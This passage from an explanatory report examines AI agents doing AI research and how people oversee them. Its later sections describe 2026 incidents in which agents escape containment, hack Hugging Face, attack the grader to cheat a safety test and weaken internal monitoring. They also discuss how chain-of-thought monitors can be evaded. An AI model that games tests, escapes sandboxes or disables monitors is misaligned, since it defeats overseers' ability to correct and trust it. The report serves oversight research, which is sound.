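People also produce convincing research that turns out to be wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists widely believed in it without good evidence until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory persuaded them otherwise. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

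Two of the reasons for distrusting agents also apply to people to some extent. Researchers write papers to satisfy reviewers, and those trained in the same field tend to share its assumptions, as the physicists did. Keeping agents out of the research would therefore not make a safety assessment reliable. The assessment could be less reliable if people then ran fewer experiments and had to decide with less evidence.

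The reply doesn't establish how agents compare with human researchers. People in a group differ more in education, temperament and interests than copies of one model do, and they rarely rewrite a paper thousands of times in response to a reviewer's score. But researchers can rerun an agent from the same starting point, read every command it issued and give it a paper with a deliberate error, none of which they can easily do with a colleague. An experiment could test whether agents' errors are harder to find than people's by planting known errors of both kinds and counting how many of each reviewers catch.

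For most research, agents may only need to be as reliable as people. If an agent's flawed idea for speeding up training passes review, the training run fails and the company tries something else. But a company that relies on a flawed safety assessment may not get a second attempt, so matching the human error rate would not be enough if that rate is already too high.

### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people judge badly. One is generalisation, in which agents train on related tasks that people can judge and, ideally, carry the skill over. If the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the agents might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But an agent could become very good at predicting the results of flawed tests. To find out whether the skill carried over, someone would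 have to judge the agent's work on the real task, which people do badly.

When people can't check an AI's work directly, they can study how its skills carry over between tasks they can check. Carlsmith describes sorting physics problems into three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only the first two. Researchers train an AI on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some indication of how it would do on the third. This method is process-focused because it builds confidence in the agent instead of in each answer. It fails if the agent behaves well only where it expects people to check.

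The other remedy, scalable oversight, improves people's ability to judge the output. People might divide a hard question into easier ones, or have two AIs debate it and judge only the point that decides the debate. But some of the smaller questions will also need difficult judgement, such as how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that depend on each other, as the ten papers did. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the question were broken into pieces and AIs debated it for them. Experts could be in the same position with superhuman research.

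Carlsmith still thinks this is achievable for agents as capable as the best human researchers, which would be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence. He proposes delegating empirical research first and using it to test and improve evaluation methods, which would make it safer to delegate conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious about delegating empirical research, because experiments that look straightforward involve many small decisions about what to test, how to set it up and how to interpret the results.

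They also suggest ways to find out how well people can check such work. Non-experts could review research with an agent's help on questions that experts find easy, and the experts' answers would show when the help works. Agents could continue real projects that finished after their training data ends, and researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with what happened. Another proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture most of its findings. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer linked results to combine, but they would have to trust that the agents hadn't left out an important study.

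## Can people keep overseeing agents that do more and more of the work?

The calculations so far used a fixed checking time and a fixed share of missed errors, regardless of how many agents a researcher was running or how long it had been since the researcher last did such work by hand. If people check more slowly or miss more errors as they delegate more, autonomy saves less time than calculated.

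### What automation leaves to people

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator handles the hardest cases, such as an unforeseen fault, and watches the machine the rest of the time. But operators used to learn how the plant behaved by doing the routine work. Without it, their manual skills deteriorate and they find it harder to recall what they once knew. Many operators in 1983 had run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

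Watching a machine is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

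Some of this applies less to research agents, because a researcher can usually pause an experiment and read the log the next morning, while a pilot may have only seconds to take over from an autopilot. The loss of knowledge is a more serious problem. Someone who hasn't debugged a training run for a year will probably take longer to see why an agent's run went wrong, and people who start their careers with agents may never have debugged a run themselves.

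Experiments on AI users support the concern about learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't, and on average weren't significantly faster. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less and felt less ownership of the result.

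Reading code and debugging are skills a person needs to oversee a coding agent. The experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but they are much weaker evidence that an engineer with ten years' experience would lose one, because the developers were learning something new.

### How overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in their 2026 paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to supervise it while trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and may ask for one approval after another. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it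 passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people have little reason to give them up before something goes wrong.

The paper also describes how poor oversight could make later models harder to oversee. Companies often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired user may approve a fluent summary that an alert user would have questioned. If the company counts that approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users would then examine the next model's work even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and don't show it happening in a product, but they cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them, which makes it plausible.

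One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also point to a growing number of users who report struggling to stay attentive. These self-reports show that the problem exists now, but not whether it will last. A study that followed the same overseers for a year or two would be much better evidence.

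The proposed remedies fall into six groups. Developers would have to build some into agents, and organisations that use agents would have to adopt the others.

| Type of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | People record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent completes a unit of work and the person reviews all the changes together |
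| Monitoring the quality of oversight | Managers check whether reviews are getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors |
| Training | People regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks or share long ones in shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the work and have no targets for output |

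Planting errors is especially useful because it measures b, the chance that a wrong result passes the check. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of b is 20%, but with so few errors the true figure could be between about 6% and 44%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones agents make. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. That is less of a problem for research agents, whose reviewers often trust them too much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

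At a leverage of 10, a researcher who spends one day a week practicing without agents produces 18% less than one who uses them all week (41 days' worth of work instead of 50). The practice could still be worthwhile if it keeps the researcher from getting worse at catching errors. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, a check that misses 40% of errors instead of 10% raises the share of accepted results that are wrong from 16% to 43%. Nobody has measured how much practice it would take to prevent that decline in skill.

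### The oversight gap

Overseers who stay alert and skilled could still fall behind if there is too much to oversee. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, the knowledge, staff and tools that make oversight possible. A company can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused to save time or money.

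Automation can increase the need for oversight because agents produce more experiments and code, and may make more errors than people do. Faster progress also makes each decision more important, since the next model could improve on the last by a much larger margin. The capacity for oversight can fall at the same time if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain know the code in less detail.

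Giving agents more of the work can also make oversight easier. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes than people. They leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. AI tools can help with reviewing, and researchers may have more time for it if they no longer write code by hand.

These changes can all happen together. Suppose a team's agents produce work that needs 100 hours of review a week and people provide 80, so the gap is 20 hours. A year later, the agents produce five times as much, but they are reliable enough that each piece of work needs only half as much review, so the total needed is 250 hours. New tools let people review twice as fast, so in 80 hours they can do what used to take 160. The gap has grown to 90 hours, even though both the agents and the tools have improved.

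The amount of work to oversee can grow quickly. At OpenAI, agent-workdays per human workday rose from 3.1 in August 2026 to 5.7 in October. If researchers spent the same share of their day on oversight in both months, each agent-workday received about 46% less oversight time in October.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, progress and oversight.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
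| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare; how much deliberate sabotage oversight catches; tests for misaligned behaviour; reductions in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work at each level of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
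| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company uses its compute; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do with and without approval |

The defect rate is the only one of these that tracks the gap directly, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Someone has to label each piece of AI-generated work, record how closely people reviewed it and trace later problems back to it. For the sabotage metric, a company tells an AI system to ruin experiments in a copy of the company's research environment, then counts how many attempts its defences catch. This measures capacity, but not how often agents would attempt sabotage in ordinary work.

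Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. For example, a company has good reason to worry if agents take part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work become more common. Chan and colleagues also want governments to set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures. Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics don't show when automation has gone too far.

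### The same attention, spread over more code

Bodkin and colleagues expect agents to produce more work than people can oversee long before that work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Programmers there submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before accepting.

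Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests that had no detectable sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with signs of AI use, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. But comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their 2024 rate in pull requests with no sign of AI use, and to 36% in those with signs.

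If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and reviewers write 46% as many comments per line, each contributor's code gets about 1.3 times as many comments as before. Where there are signs of AI use, the same calculation gives about 1.1 times. These estimates are rough because the figures cover slightly different sets of pull requests, but they suggest that people gave at least as much attention as before and spread it over much more code.

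Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because the code may have needed fewer corrections or automatic checks may have found the routine problems first. Public projects can also differ from AI companies' private code, although some staff there describe the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Asking people to explain their work

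Their proposed remedy builds on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists. The statement rules out any AI that could replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Its other red lines cover gaining undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and misleading developers or regulators about any of these dangers.

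Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a company that wants to honour the statement has to make sure its staff understand what they approve. The statement doesn't say how much they must understand, but it would achieve very little if they could satisfy it by approving a new training method they couldn't explain.

In a comprehension audit, an independent expert tests whether people understand the work they are responsible for:

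1. The auditor, who has access to the company's code and records, picks a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. After studying it, the auditor calls in the people responsible at short notice, so that they have no time to cram.
3. They answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer.
4. The auditor passes the work, passes it on condition that the team fills certain gaps, or fails it.

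At least one person on the team must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and research process. The team needs only good familiarity with the findings and analysis, and doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the work fails, the company pauses every release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. The people involved aren't disciplined, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

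Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of it would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. That is a manageable number for checking whether a company's staff are, in general, losing their ability to oversee the work. But if the company produced 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter, any particular piece would have a 98% chance of being missed by 17 random audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also let auditors choose work that is especially important or shows signs of poor review.

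Understanding an agent's work takes some of the time that the agent saves. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, an unsupervised agent with a six-minute check gave a leverage of 10.2. If the researcher also spends an hour learning each accepted result well enough to explain it, the leverage falls to about 4.5. That is still a large saving, and a company could require less understanding for less important work.

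No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria need refining in practice. An auditor who depends on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail its work, and competition could lead companies to lower the standard. Even a good audit can miss errors, because people can understand a piece of research and still be wrong about it. A researcher might explain every detail of a test for deception without seeing that models can recognise it as a test. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where people make systematic errors of judgement, a team could pass the audit and still make a serious mistake.

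### Fewer checks, better placed

Asking people to approve fewer actions could improve oversight if they used the time saved to examine the important ones. Suppose a reviewer has an hour and an agent makes 200 requests. The reviewer can spend 18 seconds on each request, or six minutes on each of the ten most consequential. If the reviewer notices 10% of serious errors in 18 seconds and 60% in six minutes, the reviewer catches more by reading only those ten, as long as they contain over a sixth of the serious errors. If they contain 80%, the reviewer catches 48% of all serious errors instead of 10%.

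Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to work somewhat like this, since they approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. How well this works depends heavily on whether people can find the errors when they look.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this question by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and shows a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

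In the first study, participants used the agent for three set tasks and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

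The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

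The researchers then built a display around the list and compared it with the standard one.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy is smaller than it looks. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because nobody rejected a correct answer, whereas two people did with the standard one. The effects on accuracy and time were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest effect was the rise in confidence when people missed an error, though it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

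The extra confidence may come from how the researchers prepared the new display. They wrote the list by hand and followed the agent's own account, even when that account was wrong. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick next to that requirement.

These studies didn't compare approving every action with making fewer checks, so they can't show which works better. But they show that people who spend a few minutes checking finished work can miss nearly half of the wrong answers, so it matters a great deal when they check and what they check. In the aquarium task, Washington state residents pay less, but the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A question at that point would have taken seconds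 to answer, but the agent would first have to identify which of its many assumptions was worth asking about.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

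- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

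These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is part of regulated products.

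Regulators could use the extra time to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard as an unsolved problem. Making overseers aware of over-reliance is unlikely to be enough. One participant in the Microsoft studies admitted they could switch off mentally when using such systems, and knowing about the habit doesn't necessarily stop it. Regulators could measure how many planted errors a reviewer misses, but they would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

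Article 14 will probably have little direct effect on agents that do AI research. The Act's original text, available in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a company also sells wouldn't qualify, but Article 14 would apply to it only in a high-risk use. AI companies will therefore mostly decide for themselves how closely people oversee their research agents, unless other laws or agreements require more.

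## How are autonomous agents kept within limits, and have the limits held?

The case for autonomy relies on software to provide some of the protection that people provide by approving each step. If an agent can't reach anything valuable, nobody needs to read its commands before it runs them. But in 2026, agents at OpenAI got past their limits more than once, and the company twice paused some of its training.

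### The parts of a safe harness

Five parts of a harness make it safer for agents to work unsupervised. Each saves people some work but creates other work for them, mostly before an agent starts or after something goes wrong.

| Part | What it does | Human work it saves | Human work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Gives the agent only the files, tools and accounts its task needs | Approving harmless steps | Deciding what each task needs, and granting more when an agent gets stuck |
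| Isolated workspace | Separates whatever the agent runs from other systems | Reading code before it runs, and repairing damage | Building the workspace and testing it for gaps |
| Protected records | Keep a log that the agent can't alter | Watching the agent as it works | Maintaining the log, and reading it after a problem |
| Automated monitoring | Searches the agent's activity for signs of trouble | Reading most of the log | Investigating alerts, and finding out what the monitor misses |
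| Approval for irreversible actions | Holds a few steps until a person agrees | Approving everything else | Listing those steps in advance and judging each one properly |

A company can spread much of the added work over many tasks. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, an unsupervised agent with a six-minute check gave a leverage of 10.2. If a secure workspace takes 200 hours to build and is used for 1,000 such tasks, it adds 12 minutes to each and lowers the leverage to 8.1. If it is used for only 100 tasks, it adds two hours to each and lowers the leverage to 2.9.

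The monitor can also catch escapes that the workspace fails to prevent. If the workspace fails to contain an agent once in 1,000 attempts and the monitor misses one escape in ten, an agent gets out unnoticed once in 10,000 attempts, assuming the two failures are independent. But an agent skilled enough to get out may also be good at avoiding the monitor, in which case the true figure could be close to one in 1,000.

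Requiring approval helps only if the harness recognises which actions need it. Feng and colleagues treat this as an open problem when the agent itself has to decide. They also worry that an agent with its own aims could exploit inattentive users to get increasingly risky actions approved. A fixed list in the software of actions that need approval, such as deleting data or publishing code, at least doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

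Automated monitors can do most of the reading needed to oversee agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors first examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more computing power and review the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

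Several stages of review are useful because real violations are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and the first detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 100 false alarms, which would take people about 50 hours a day to clear at half an hour each. If an AI investigator correctly dismisses 95% of them, people need only two and a half hours. But each stage can miss a real violation. If the detector flags 90% of real violations and the investigator passes on 90% of those, the two together catch 81%.

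Automated monitoring saves human time but uses more computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore have to run about 17% fewer agents.

### The limits that failed in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provided isolated workspaces for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, so much of this training consists of agents working without supervision. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also shifting resources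 towards safety.

The agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to do well on an internal safety test. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that thousands of them worked together and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. After finding the answers, they kept going and turned to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the incident at OpenAI's offices, was surprised by how closely the agents studied the scoring.

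Before this, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't applied it to every training run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring to all such training and testing for its more capable models. Problems continued in the autumn:

- On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The automatic stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).
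- On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that this happened during internal coding tasks.
- On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

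OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October without internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the company first had teams of agents try to break out of their workspaces, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused some of its advanced training.

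The limits failed in these incidents, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents stayed within them, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate. Some of the failures arose in training or security tests, where agents may face harder tasks than a researcher would normally set. The October disclosure is more relevant to everyday research, since coding is most of what research agents do. It also shows why an agent allowed to change a company's code shouldn't be able to change the monitors and records that cover it.

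### What the restrictions cost

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model, released the next month, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. As a further restriction, OpenAI then required Astra to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall.

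The percentages imply that other models had already been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as the Astra class (0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172). The total computing power in use therefore fell by only about 2% after the August restrictions.

The loss to research was probably greater, because researchers had presumably chosen the Astra experiments expecting more from them than from the work that replaced them. OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for the sharper disruption in July, but says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research at great cost. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

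OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls restrict one of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures measure what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction kept one risky model out of insecure environments while most other work went on, but it did much less to slow AI development as a whole, because the computing power moved to other models. Whether the result is encouraging depends on which of these was the aim.

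### Why monitoring could limit progress

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that the company's main monitoring method has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI rewards the outcome of this reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

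A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in Fortune (2026), so monitoring that reasoning can miss them. Pachocki answered that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals.

OpenAI's evaluations now indicate that it can rely on the method less than before. Pachocki gives three reasons:

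- A model's reasoning increasingly mixes with its messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can't leave the reasoning entirely alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last of these would be a problem even if models never tried to hide anything. If a model has to write ten lines to work out how to cheat on a test, a monitor can read them. But if a later model can work it out without writing anything, the monitor can check only its actions, which may look like ordinary work.

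Monitoring matters so much to Pachocki because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will behave in situations unlike their training, so developers have to observe them. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. If observation becomes unreliable, a company can't tell which parts of its alignment training have worked. Pachocki thinks companies should scale up AI only as far as their confidence in its safety allows, so weaker monitoring would mean slower progress. He hopes combining written reasoning with signals from inside the model will help.

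Pachocki supports automated alignment research partly because past advances in safety have depended on general advances in AI. For instance, people could read a model's reasoning only once models could reason in writing. He also thinks people may need more powerful AI to develop a theory of how models generalise and to defend against dangerous agents. But alignment may not improve faster than intelligence, so he also supports slowdowns. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

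The two parts of this plan depend on each other more than the essay acknowledges. Agents that do alignment research need monitoring too, and their conclusions about whether a model is honest are among the hardest results to check. A slowdown would give people time to improve the monitoring, but only if the company uses it for that. Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses on automating research because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is a competitive reason rather than a safety one. His warning about monitoring deserves more weight than his strategy, since OpenAI has little commercial reason to say that its own safeguards are getting weaker.

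### Do detected incidents show that oversight works?

Defenders of autonomy can reply that people know about these incidents because someone detected them. OpenAI found the compromise in July, shut down the affected service, let outsiders investigate and strengthened its defences. A company that reports no incidents may not be looking for them. This reply is a good answer to the claim that people have already lost control of agents, but it doesn't show that the limits are adequate.

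One weakness is that detection can come late. Sabin reports that OpenAI's teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, but this didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. An alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

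Known incidents also don't show how many others went unnoticed, but two independent reviews can give a rough estimate. Suppose one review finds 20 incidents and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second review found half of the first one's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which implies a total of 30. Together the reviews found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. If they had only three incidents in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 100, with 68 undiscovered. These estimates would be too low if both reviews missed the best-hidden incidents. METR and Redwood's discovery of new vulnerabilities suggests that OpenAI's own checks were some way from complete.

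People also needed agents' help to understand what had happened. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, and they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra told Sabin that the investigators don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm it.

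Cotra calls focusing only on securing the test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for gaps if their motivations stay the same. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. Better models can also help defenders, as they did when OpenAI used agents to find flaws in its workspaces. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. It is unclear which side will improve faster, so a workspace that contained this year's agents may not contain next year's. If Cotra is right, better security mainly gives companies more time to train agents that don't try to get out.

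### Granting autonomy in steps

A company could give agents more freedom only as evidence accumulates that they can handle it. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would state the highest of their five levels, named for the user's role, at which an agent may operate with a particular model, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would go through the following steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, a working copy of the agent. With it comes an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent acts at the requested level and no higher.
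2. The outside body runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves as claimed.
3. It issues the certificate, or asks for a revised agent or better evidence.
4. If the developer later changes the agent's tools, model or environment, it has to renew the certificate. Minor changes could get a faster review.

A certificate would show when an agent involves its user, but not whether its actions are safe. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money by itself and another that first needs a simple approval. If the user readily approves, the two carry similar risks. Reviews could also lag behind agents' progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at the current rate, agents' time horizons grow by about 60% over that period. Reviewing a single agent should be quicker, but a developer might need many such reviews.

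OpenAI has applied a version of this approach to training. It held back its largest reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. But the company itself decides when the evidence is good enough. Pachocki's proposal for mandatory standards would give outsiders a say in that decision.

A clean record is the most obvious evidence for taking a step, but it is only as good as the monitoring behind it. The earlier upper limit on an agent's failure rate after n clean tasks, about 3/n, assumes that someone would notice every failure. If the monitor catches only a share d of real violations, the limit rises to about

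3 / (n × d)

After 300 tasks with no detected violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 2% if the monitor catches half of all violations, and 10% if it catches a tenth. A company can estimate d, the share of violations the monitor catches, by planting some. If the monitor catches all of 60 planted violations, it probably misses no more than 5% of violations of that kind. Agents may hide real violations better than the company hides planted ones, especially if their written reasoning becomes less informative, so the test needs repeating with each new model.

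The amount of evidence required should also depend on how much damage the agent could do. If a new permission makes the worst accident 100 times as harmful, the violation rate has to be 100 times lower to keep the expected harm the same. Showing this only from tasks completed without a violation would take 100 times as many tasks. It is often more practical to limit the harm, for example by keeping backups or giving the agent a copy of a system. For a research agent, the steps might look like this.

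| New freedom | Main added risk | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments in an isolated workspace without approval | Wasted computing power and misleading results | Earlier results held up on data the agent hadn't seen |
| Running large experiments overnight, within a budget | Problems that grow while nobody is watching | The monitor caught planted violations, and staff tested the automatic stop |
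| Using the internet or shared company systems | Harm to other people or organisations | Outside testers tried to defeat the limits, and the agent had a long clean record under a tested monitor |
| Changing the monitoring, or how the company trains the next model | Loss of the means to notice mistakes | A clean record isn't enough, so people who understand each change should approve it |

A new model shouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's permissions, because it may behave differently or find gaps the old one missed. The company should also be able to revoke a permission after a serious violation. That requires a stop that works under realistic conditions, and OpenAI's automatic stop did not in September.
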